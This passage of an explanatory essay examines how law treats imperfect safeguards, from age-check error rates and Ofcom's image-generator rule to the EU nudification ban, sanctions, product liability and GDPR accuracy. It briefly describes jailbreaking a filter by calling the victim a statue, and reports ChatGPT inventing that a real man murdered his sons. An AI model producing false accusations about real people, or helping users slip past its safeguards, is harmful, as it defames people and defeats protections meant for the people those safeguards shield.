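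OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, says the system is "not perfect", but neither document gives an error rate. The only public figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder's summary, the system classed about 12% of minors as adults, at a time when ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would have had the adult version. In the illustrative example, a 12% false acceptance rate would let in 12,000 children instead of 1,000.

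The 12% is hard to interpret without the matching error rate for adults. OpenAI could lower it by treating more users of uncertain age as minors, but that would restrict more adults, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were already stuck in the teenage version. The figure also doesn't show how many of those minors the system classified with low confidence. The cautious default applies only when confidence is low, so it doesn't protect a 15-year-old whom the system classifies as an adult with high confidence.

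A false rejection harms an adult less on ChatGPT than on a pornography site, because the adult can keep using ChatGPT with some content restricted. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to accept more false rejections than a site that shuts people out.

Ofcom examined four social media services that rely on age inference. It had no group of users with known ages to test, so it asked each service how many users had child protections on their accounts and compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children used the service. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's estimates, and Ofcom concluded that these services may have missed a significant proportion of their child users.

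This is weaker evidence than a laboratory error rate. Ofcom's estimates included people who browse without logging in, whereas the services mostly counted accounts, which could explain part of the gap. Comparing totals can also make a service look more accurate than it is. If it missed 100,000 children and wrongly restricted 100,000 adults, the errors would cancel out and its total would look right. Ofcom still expects services to replace or supplement inference unless they can show with reliable evidence that theirs is highly effective. It doesn't have to prove first that inference fails.

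Ofcom also objects that age inference works only after a child has signed up and used the service for a while, so Ofcom considers it unsuitable for enforcing a minimum age, however accurate it becomes.

### What happens on live sites

The 32 services in Ofcom's July report carried out more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. That total excludes age inference. The services, which included 19 pornography sites and four dating services, were not a representative sample. Most could cite accuracy measures, supplier tests or certificates. Fewer could show that they had systematically tested their checks in real conditions after launch. Only six supplied figures on successful appeals, so there is little evidence of how many adults the checks wrongly refuse.

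Dating apps' own figures can make under-age use look rarer than it is. After the initial age check, the four services identified fewer than 0.04% of users as under 18 through user reports or automated detection. But in a panel that tracks people's devices, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds who use the internet visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps in December 2025, the same share as in May, before the new duties began. These visitors spent an average of one to four hours over the month, depending on the app, which suggests that some got past the age check.

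The panel had only 118 people of that age in December, so the 12% represents about 14 teenagers, and the true share could be several points higher or lower. It is still better evidence than the 0.04%, which counts only the children the apps caught. Ofcom concluded that the checks were unlikely to keep all older teenagers out. At the time, two of the four services had no liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, and several had no challenge age. The services have since begun to fix both problems.

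Evidence from pornography sites is more encouraging about the checks themselves. Ofcom tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each. About 8% visited a pornography site, but 87% of the visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests many children met an age check and left. Five children had visited such sites both in this study and in one before the duties began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight after it introduced checks. Five children are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but it is plausible that checks reduce visits.

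Half of the children who visited pornography sites reached at least one that had no age check. One 14-year-old boy spent 25 minutes in a single session moving between a search engine and 15 sites, and finally stayed on a page that had no check. Every check he met may have worked, and more accurate software on the sites that had checks would not have stopped him.

Children can also get past an accurate check if a parent or older sibling takes it for them or shares an account that has already passed. Most of the services Ofcom studied do not routinely repeat checks, so one adult's selfie can unlock an account for whoever uses it later. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once that user has verified it, which spares adults further trouble but creates the same weakness. In the illustrative example, if 2% of the 100,000 children used an adult's account, 2,000 would get in that way, twice as many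 as through the check's own errors.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many children get around age checks. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, 16% told Ofcom they knew how to get around highly effective checks, and 5% said they had done so in the past year. The 5% is probably too low, because some children will not admit it to a researcher. The estimated number of daily users of virtual private networks rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million after the duties began, but the data do not show how many of the new users were children.

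Before the duties, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content on social media in the previous four weeks, compared with 73% afterwards. These figures are weak evidence about the accuracy of age checks, because a platform can correctly identify a child and still fail to recognise a harmful video. Some services also check age only when a user tries to open adult material.

eSafety's finding that a substantial proportion of Australian under-16s still had accounts three months into the ban needs similar care. Some of those children may have kept an old account that the platform never questioned. Others may have opened a new one with a false birth date, borrowed a sibling's face or fooled an age-estimation tool. Only the last group would count against the tool's accuracy. The others got through because of how, or whether, the platform used it. The trial's favourable results and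 eSafety's poor ones can therefore both be right.

### Should there be a pass mark?

The Age Verification Providers Association, which had feared legal disputes if the law contained no numbers, also wanted a less demanding standard for younger users. According to Biometric Update, the association argued that strict verification at 13 would be impractical because there is less data about children, but that "Broadly Effective Age Assurance" could at least reduce the number of under-age accounts. Ofcom had cited a lack of independent evidence that checks could distinguish children of different ages to a highly effective standard. The association called this a straw man because it was proposing a lower standard.

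Tiers make sense where some errors are more serious than others. Letting a 12-year-old open a social media account a year early is less serious than exposing that child to pornography. But each tier needs a stated error rate, or "broadly effective" will be as open to argument as "highly effective".

International standards help with the vocabulary and methods. *Part C* of the Age Assurance Technology Trial refers to IEEE 2089.1-2024, a standard for online age verification, and to the final draft of ISO/IEC 27566-1, a framework for age assurance systems. A company and a regulator that use the same framework can agree on what they are measuring, but how many children may get past the checks remains a policy choice.

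A single number is also hard to apply across methods. Ofcom and the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, commissioned a study of whether accuracy could be measured consistently across services. The DRCF, the forum in which British digital regulators cooperate, published it. The study distinguishes methods that estimate an age, for which mean error is meaningful, from methods that return only a yes or no. Mean error can't be calculated for a bank check, for example, because the check doesn't estimate an age.

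False acceptance and false rejection rates depend on who takes the test. Suppose the law allowed a check to pass at most 1% of children. A vendor could test a group in which one child in ten was 17 and the rest were much younger. If the check passed 10% of the 17-year-olds and none of the others, it would meet the limit. NIST's Challenge 25 test avoids this problem by looking at people close to 17. A useful pass mark would also have to be based on people close to that age, and would have to specify the lighting, the cameras, the tricks testers should try and the results required for each demographic group.

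Advocates of flexible criteria can fairly say that such a rule would be long and soon out of date, because the best rate in NIST's test fell from 4.7% to 1.7% in about a year. That is a better reason to keep the number out of statute than to have no number. A regulator could publish a minimum standard for checks on people within a year or two of the age limit and revise it annually, which would let small sites reject poor products without employing statisticians.

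The industry wants to go further and make certification a sufficient defence to lawsuits and enforcement, Biometric Update reported. This would be risky if the certificate covered only the product, because it would protect services that had disabled or weakened key safeguards. The providers' association told Ofcom that fake licences and video-game avatars typically get past a check only on such services. A safe defence would have to depend on an audit of the settings each site uses, including its challenge age and liveness detection, and lapse if the site changed them.

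## Rules that allow no failure

Under the age-check rules, a child can get past a check without the site having broken the law. Other rules appear to allow no failures. A company breaches an absolute duty whenever the forbidden outcome occurs, whatever care it took. Strict liability also does not depend on fault, but a regulator or claimant may still have to prove other things, and the company may have defences.

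These rules are the best evidence that some laws require certainty. A US bank that pays a sanctioned person has violated sanctions even if it used the best screening software available. An English court held a blood service liable for infections it had no way of detecting in individual bags. Europe's data protection authorities have written about ChatGPT that technical impossibility does not excuse breaking data protection law. Every system fails sometimes, so an engineer could fairly conclude that these rules require the impossible. Whether they do depends on what happens to a company after an error it could not have avoided.

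### Ofcom's rule for image generators

The Online Safety Act treats AI-generated pornography as published by the tool's provider, even if only one user sees the image, "no matter for how short a time". A tool designed to make pornography therefore needs highly effective age checks. If a tool has another purpose, Ofcom expects the provider to find out whether it can produce pornography. The provider could then block certain words in prompts, remove pornography from the training data, or use a classifier to catch explicit images before the user sees them. It could also have testers try to defeat these safeguards (red teaming).

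To keep the tool outside the pornography duties, the safeguards must "secure the outcome of preventing the creation of pornographic content". Ofcom gives no tolerable failure rate. Suppose an image generator handles 10 million prompts a day and its filters miss one explicit image per million prompts. It will produce ten explicit images a day, so on a literal reading the provider has not secured the outcome. In the same document, Ofcom accepts that some children may get round an age check, and its examples of failure include a check that "routinely fails". A site might therefore comply with an age check that wrongly passes one child in 100, even though the image generator's much lower failure rate might not be accepted.

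The rationale for the difference is that the filter determines whether the duties apply at all, whereas an age check is a way of meeting them. A provider whose filter sometimes fails can still comply by checking ages, and then it only has to ensure that children are not "normally able" to encounter pornography. But age checks are expensive for the provider of a general-purpose tool, who would have to check British users' ages because of a few images that hardly any of them will see. The provider probably can't argue that its filter protects children just as well, because the Act requires protection "by the use of" age verification or estimation.

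Ofcom may also intend "secure the outcome" less strictly, as a requirement for controls that work rather than written terms alone. Its one example of an inadequate safeguard is a clause in the terms of service telling users not to make pornography. The definitions also narrow the rule by exempting pornography that consists only of text, so a chatbot's erotic story does not bring the chatbot within these duties.

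Ofcom also chooses which cases to pursue. It can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it must have regard to the principle of acting only where action is needed. It prioritises cases by risk of harm, strategic significance and the resources required. A few stray images from a well-filtered tool would presumably be a low priority, but the provider has no right to insist on that.

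### The EU's ban on nudification

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices altogether, whereas companies may sell high-risk systems that meet set requirements. Each ban defines a practice by what the system does, and sometimes also by where it is used or what effect it has. For example, employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban applies even to software that reads emotions perfectly. A company can be sure of complying with such a ban by not selling or using the product.

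That is much harder with a general-purpose image generator, which may do the forbidden thing although nobody designed it to. Legislators faced this problem when they added a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Members of the European Parliament approved the package of amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, press release, *AI Act*). The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

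The legal text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Read alone, these provisions look absolute, but the next paragraph limits them. A provider may not put a system on the market in either of two cases:

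- Generating the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that comes to light.

The ban does not apply to a provider that takes reasonable safety measures, unless its system is intended for the forbidden use. An app sold for undressing people in photographs is illegal however many filters it has. A general image generator is legal if its safeguards are reasonable, even though a determined user may occasionally defeat them.

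The regulation is less clear about how effective these safeguards must be. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which sounds close to Ofcom's wording. But recital 12, which explains the provision but is not binding, treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. A measure can therefore be adequate without reducing that likelihood to zero. The word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider will need test results to show that its filters work.

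In April, while the text was still under negotiation, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when other people misuse their systems or jailbreak them, meaning bypass their restrictions. The final text gives providers only part of this protection. They must take account of foreseeable jailbreaks that need no significant technical modification, and respond when users find new ones. Suppose a user discovers that describing the victim as a statue gets past the filter. If the provider's safeguards were otherwise sound, it has probably not broken the law at that point, but it probably has broken it if the trick is still circulating months later and it has done nothing.

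Openly released models are a harder case because the provider cannot monitor or update copies that people have downloaded. Recital 12 requires only corrective measures that are reasonable for the way a system was released. Many hobbyists can add a small file produced by extra training to a model in minutes, and the recital does not make clear whether this is a "significant technical modification". Much of the ban's effect on open models will depend on the answer.

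The rule for deployers, those who use the systems, applies only if they do so in order to make the forbidden material, so accidental generation is not a breach. Euronews (2026) reported that the ban would also affect users who exploit AI to make such content. This is true of businesses but not of people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes them. A teenager who makes such an image of a classmate at home falls under criminal law instead.

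### Sanctions: liability first, leniency afterwards

American sanctions law comes closer to an absolute rule. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps lists of people and companies that Americans may not do business with. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* has a section on "Strict Liability Regulations", under which OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a company that did not know it was dealing with a sanctioned party. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation.

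A software error at Apple shows how this works. In 2015 OFAC sanctioned SIS, a Slovenian company that sold apps in Apple's App Store. Apple's screening tool failed to match "SIS DOO", the name in its own records, with "SIS d.o.o." on the sanctions list, and Apple kept hosting the apps and paying for them. Apple reported the problem itself and settled with OFAC in 2019 for $466,912, against a maximum penalty of more than $74 million.

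The gap between those two figures comes from OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009). OFAC first decides whether a case is egregious, mainly by asking whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and whether it knew what it was doing. It then considers whether the company reported the violation voluntarily. These two answers fix a base penalty. For a single prohibited payment of $1 million, under the main sanctions statute and at the 2025 limits, the base penalties are:

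| | Company reported the violation | Company did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $188,850 | $377,700 |
| Egregious | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

OFAC adjusts the base penalty for other factors, including the company's compliance programme, and usually cuts it by up to 25% for a first violation. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *OFAC Begins to Solidify Long-Awaited Guidance on Expected Elements* (2019) that OFAC's rules do not specifically require companies to have a compliance programme. But in its framework for such programmes, OFAC promises to "consider favorably" companies that had an effective one at the time of the violation. It can also send a cautionary letter instead of a penalty, or take no action.

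A company with excellent screening software therefore still violates the law if the software misses one prohibited payment. The company has to produce much the same evidence as it would under a duty to take reasonable steps, such as test results, staff training and records of past fixes. Good evidence reduces the penalty but does not remove the breach.

### Compensation for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) uses strict liability to compensate people for harm. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, and therefore AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

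An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses and, for AI, the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. If a product exists to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm does, the court must also consider any failure to prevent it.

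Outsiders can seldom see how an AI system works, so in some cases the Directive has courts presume a defect or causal link that the claimant cannot prove. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, which is much easier for a developer that kept good test records.

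The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, unless the defect came from software or a missing security update within the manufacturer's control. Another defence applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. EU countries may exclude this defence in some circumstances.

A case under the 1985 directive shows that the second defence can fail even when an error was unavoidable. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions sued the English blood service. The service knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The High Court held that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood. It rejected the defence because the risk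 was known, even though nobody could detect the virus in a particular bag.

By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its model sometimes invents facts could not call that tendency undiscoverable, even if it could not predict which answers would be wrong. This reasoning strongly supports the view that the law demands perfection, but English judges have since retreated from part of it. In two cases about hip implants, decided in 2016 and 2018, the High Court held that whether a risk was avoidable can be relevant to whether a product is defective. The EU's courts will have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from an AI system that everyone knows is fallible.

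Even on the strict view, the Directive does not forbid a manufacturer from selling an imperfect product. Suppose a company sells a million devices, one in 100,000 injures someone because of a defect, and the average claim is €50,000. The company will pay €500,000, or 50 cents per device, and can insure against it. Strict liability makes the company, rather than the ten injured people, bear the cost of the residual risk, but it does not require the company to eliminate that risk. This arrangement is harder to accept when a defect kills someone.

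The Directive also limits the harm that counts to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property that its owner uses only for professional purposes, and data that has any professional use. Someone whose reputation suffers because a chatbot falsely accuses them of a crime will usually have to rely on other laws.

### When a chatbot is wrong about a person

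Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". The same sentence requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct, without delay, data that is inaccurate given the purposes for which they use it.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this principle against OpenAI twice. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and that it could block prompts containing the person's name, but this would also suppress everything else about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it had replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving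 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

noyb reads the accuracy requirement strictly. On its view, a company that cannot make its output about people accurate may not use the technology to produce such output, and a small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not help. European authorities have supported part of this. In May 2024 a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, published preliminary views on ChatGPT. It accepted that the system's probabilistic nature can lead to made-up output. But it also wrote that warning users is not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle, and that companies cannot invoke technical impossibility to justify breaches.

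Other decisions have been more accommodating. In April 2023 the Italian authority, which had temporarily halted ChatGPT in Italy, required OpenAI to let people have false information about them corrected or, if correction was technically infeasible, erased. The authority thus accepted that OpenAI might be unable to correct a false statement. The complaint noyb filed in Austria had produced no public ruling eleven months later, when the group filed its Norwegian complaint.

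The strict reading has a basis in the text, because "every reasonable step" qualifies only the duty to erase and correct, not the earlier duty to be accurate. Still, the softer reading seems better. If every false statement were automatically a breach, the second half of the sentence would add little, since the company would already have broken the law before it could take any steps. The EU's Court of Justice has also tied accuracy to purpose. In *Nowak* (2017), it explained that a candidate's wrong exam answers are not inaccurate data, because the script exists to record what the candidate knew.

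That argument works when a novelist asks a chatbot for a fictional murderer, but it doesn't help OpenAI with Holmen, who asked a factual question about a real person. The softer reading doesn't excuse doing nothing, either. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to print certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely said went to prison for bribery. Blocking a name is crude, but it shows that a company unable to correct a statement may be able to stop repeating it. An authority could well consider that step reasonable for an invented murder but excessive for a wrong birthday.

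The Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that an authority may fine a company under the GDPR only if the company committed the infringement intentionally or negligently. As with the blood, this requirement protects a company less when it already knows about the problem. OpenAI warns its users about false answers, so it would struggle to argue that it did not foresee one.

### Can a company use the leeway in advance?

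One fair objection is that even the strictest of these regimes seldom punishes every unavoidable error in full, but its force depends on where the leeway is. A company has to decide whether to launch a product before anyone has complained about it, so a regulator's leniency two years later may be of little use in making that decision.

Leeway in the definition of an offence helps providers before they launch. The provider of an image generator can read Article 5, build safeguards and launch in the belief that it is acting lawfully. A defence helps in the same way if the provider can check its conditions in advance. But it is hard to know how much safeguarding is enough. The Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines for the nudification ban when the ban took effect, and the consultation runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella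 bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Providers already face fines of up to €35 million. In June, *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had criticised the bans as rushed and argued that legislators should have used the AI Act's own review procedure. EDRi was defending that procedure rather than the providers, who now have to comply without final guidelines.

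Leeway in the penalty is less useful but still has some value. A bank can look at OFAC's published guidelines, estimate how often its software will miss a match, and budget for the penalties. But it still can't promise its board or its customers that it will never violate sanctions. A lower fine doesn't help a company that needs to make that promise, perhaps because a contract or a licence depends on it.

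The least useful kind of leeway is a regulator's discretion over whom to pursue. Ofcom may never pursue a tool that produces ten explicit images a day, but its priorities can change after a scandal. A provider would be unwise to tell investors that the tool is outside the pornography duties merely because Ofcom has not acted.

The objection also overlooks that absolute rules make clear what counts as compliance. A bank knows exactly what sanctions law forbids and is uncertain only about whether its software will catch every case. The law allows the image provider some failures, but nobody has told the provider how many. Replacing an absolute rule with a flexible one gives a careful company a better chance of complying but makes it harder for the company to know whether it has.

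American courts offer some protection when a rule is unclear. In 2017 OFAC fined ExxonMobil $2 million over contracts with Rosneft, a Russian oil company. Rosneft was not on the relevant list, but its president, Igor Sechin, was, and he had signed the contracts. Exxon argued that US officials had described the sanctions as aimed at Sechin's personal dealings. In 2019 a federal court in Texas cancelled the fine because OFAC had not given fair notice that the sanctions covered contracts he signed for Rosneft. The same argument would not have helped Apple, which had fair notice that it could not deal with SIS but failed to recognise the name.

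## Duties to take reasonable or practicable steps

To decide whether a company took reasonable steps, a court usually considers what harm the company could have foreseen, which measures were available, what they would have cost and what people knew at the time. The company needs records to back up its account.

In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a case about the knitting industry, the UK Supreme Court judged employers partly by what they knew. Mrs Baker's hearing suffered after years of factory noise between 85 and 90 decibels. Specialists already knew that such noise could damage some people's hearing, but a 1972 government code had set the limit at 90 decibels. The court held, by three to two, that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. Two larger companies were liable from 1985 because they had understood the danger sooner. By the same reasoning, an AI developer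 whose own tests reveal a danger may have to do more about it than competitors who have missed it.

### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

British employers must ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the usual definition of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, and the board argued that it could not reasonably have shored up its roadways. Lord Justice Asquith said a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and escapes liability only by showing that these would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The board had not shown this, so the miner's widow won.

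An employer must therefore adopt some measures that cost more than they are worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the safety regulator's staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as meaning the same thing.)

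Most employers never need to do the calculation. They follow good practice, meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. An employer that prefers another method must show that it works at least as well. A stricter standard does not become compulsory just because a few companies have adopted it. There may be no relevant good practice for a new technology, and many AI developers are in this position. HSE then expects the company to follow whatever existing practice fits and to compare the risk of going no further with the cost of doing more.

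HSE also warns its staff that "ALARP does not represent zero risk" and that people will sometimes be harmed even when an employer has complied. The European Commission argued that this standard was too lenient and took Britain to the EU's Court of Justice, which dismissed the case in 2007. HSE had pointed out that some other member states write their safety laws in absolute terms and let the courts apply them flexibly. The British wording gives employers that flexibility before an accident as well as at trial.

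The word "gross" has less legal authority behind it than HSE's guidance might suggest. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, a safety magazine article, notes that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and came before the 1974 Act. In *Baker*, Lord Mance thought that the criteria for reasonable practicability largely matched those for ordinary negligence. But an employer that rejected a precaution merely because its cost exceeded its benefit would take a considerable legal risk, because HSE enforces the stricter test.

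### How much risk is tolerable

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three bands. The figures are a person's annual chance of dying from the activity.

| Band | Workers | Members of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, save in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
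| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Keep the existing controls working |

The limit for workers is far above the risk most of them face, since their average risk of a fatal accident is below 1 in 100,000 a year. The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers. HSE also has a separate guideline for disasters, which says an accident that could kill 50 or more people should have a chance of less than 1 in 5,000 a year.

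These are guidelines and do not appear in the Act. In *Risk tolerability targets*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how industry uses such targets. One mistake is to assume that meeting the upper limit is enough. A factory that reduces a worker's risk to 1 in 1,100 has only reached the tolerable band, where it must still take every reasonably practicable measure. HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind the bands.

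### The price of a machine guard

Suppose 20 people work around a machine, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by it in any year. A guard that lasts ten years would cut that risk by 90%, preventing an average of 0.0018 deaths a year. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of that is the value placed on the human loss, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output. The guard is therefore worth about £4,075 a year, or about £38,000 over ten years after discounting at the effective rate of 1.5% that HSE uses for safety benefits.

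In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would reject any guard that cost more than £38,000. Gross disproportion changes the sum. A checklist of HSE's views, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), lets a company reject a measure only if:

costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor

HSE has no formula for the factor. Its nuclear specialists start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 3, the company would have to spend at most about £114,000. It would have to buy a £100,000 guard, which costs 2.6 times the benefit, but could probably refuse one at £150,000.

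The answer depends heavily on the estimated risk. If the real chance of death is 1 in 20,000, the benefit falls to about £19,000, and the £100,000 guard costs more than five times that. Few companies can estimate the chance of a rare death that precisely. HSE therefore advises companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, and it does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument. A full analysis would also count the non-fatal injuries that the guard prevents. An AI developer would find the exercise harder because a new model has no accident records, while machine guards have decades of them.

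### When hackers get in

Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to secure personal data with measures "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art and the cost. In 2019 hackers took data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it online. One of them sued the agency for about €510, fearing that somebody would misuse the data.

In that case, C-340/21 (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the breach alone did not prove that the agency's security was inadequate, because the GDPR sets up a system for managing risk rather than eliminating it. But the agency had to prove that its measures were appropriate. A national court must examine the measures, and an expert's report is not always necessary or sufficient. The agency also could not avoid paying compensation merely because criminals had caused the damage, and the claimant's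 fear could count as damage.

Under C-340/21, a company must prove that its defences were adequate. If it has deleted its security logs and nobody can tell whether the defences were sound, it loses, although it would have won if the claimant had to prove that they were inadequate.

In *R v Chargot* (2008), a case about a worker who died driving a dumper truck, the House of Lords held that an injury at work is initial evidence that the employer failed to ensure safety. Under British safety law, the employer must then prove that it did everything reasonably practicable.

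A company's failure to meet its own standards can count against it. In 2025 Britain's data protection regulator fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over an attack that exposed the data of 6.6 million people. Capita's software had raised an alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the infected device, compared with its target of one hour.

### Money laundering without "zero failure"

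The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. It wants banks to take a risk-based approach, with closer checks on riskier customers, such as foreign politicians, and simpler ones on the rest. Its 2014 guidance for banks states that the risk-based approach is not a "zero failure" approach, because criminals may still use a bank that has taken all reasonable measures. Similarly, a supervisor may not fine a bank under the British regulations if the bank took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence.

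Supervisors still punish failures heavily. In 2021 a British court fined NatWest £264.8 million for failing to monitor a gold dealer properly. The bank had expected the dealer to turn over £15 million a year, but the dealer deposited about £365 million in five years, much of it in cash. In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the online bank Monzo £21.1 million for weak controls, which had let customers open accounts with implausible addresses such as Buckingham Palace. The FCA did not have to show that any customer had laundered money.

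Both banks had poor systems, so neither case contradicts FATF. A bank with good systems still has reason to worry, because investigators looking through millions of transactions can usually find an alert that somebody should have pursued.

A bank may also have to go to court to defend an unfamiliar method, even when a flexible duty allows it. The Dutch online bank bunq used data analysis, including AI, to work out what customers wanted an account for, instead of asking each of them. The Dutch central bank objected, but in 2022 an appeals tribunal ruled that it had not shown that this method broke the law. The tribunal did uphold some of the criticism of bunq's checks on high-risk customers.

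### Platforms and foreseeable harm

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the systemic risks of their services, such as harm to children or to elections, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, with particular consideration for fundamental rights. Suggested measures include changing recommendation algorithms and checking users' ages. A recital adds that measures should be proportionate to the provider's economic capacity.

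The word "effective" means that a platform cannot comply just by offering safety tools. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok had not done enough about features such as infinite scroll, which may encourage compulsive use. The Commission thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. TikTok rejected the findings.

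Australia's Parliament passed a comparable law, the Digital Duty of Care bill, on 25 November 2026. The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* describes a duty to take "reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable online harms". This duty is much broader than the country's minimum-age rule, which concerns only who may hold an account. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the new law covers games, apps and AI chatbots. The government had proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million, but a deal with the Greens raised it to 5% of a company's global revenue.

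*Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the law does not cover low-risk small businesses. It also quotes academics who expect that people harmed by a platform's design will be able to sue the platform. If they can, both eSafety and private claimants will bring cases about what is reasonable, and a platform that satisfies the regulator could still lose to a user in court.

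Critics say the law is vague. The US ambassador, David Brat, said that "vaguely defined 'harms'" and heavy penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined the clarity of the standard and the weight platforms should give to privacy and cost.

### Vague duties and safe harbours

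British railways have applied "reasonably practicable" for decades, but still do so unevenly. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), a review of Network Rail, which runs most of the country's tracks, found a mature method for level crossings but seemingly no clear view elsewhere of the right disproportion factor. Arup also looked at other organisations, including an energy company that used factors from 1 to 100. The choice of factor can decide whether a safety measure is required. With a factor of 2, the company in the earlier example could refuse the £100,000 guard, but with a factor of 10 it would have to pay for a guard costing up to £381,000.

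ORR, the rail regulator, recommended better training and a standard cost-benefit tool. A year later, ORR reported that the industry had strengthened its approach, with updated guidance and an online course. These changes should help companies do the calculation consistently, but they cannot settle how much a life is worth or how large a disproportion is "gross".

Codes of practice can remove more of the doubt, depending on their legal effect:

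- Under the GDPR, following an approved code is only one element a company can use to show that its security is appropriate.
- Under British safety law, an employer that ignored a relevant approved code has to prove that it complied in some other way.
- Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a service that adopts the measures Ofcom recommends in a code counts as complying with the duty they address.
- In Ohio, a company whose security programme follows a recognised framework has a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches.

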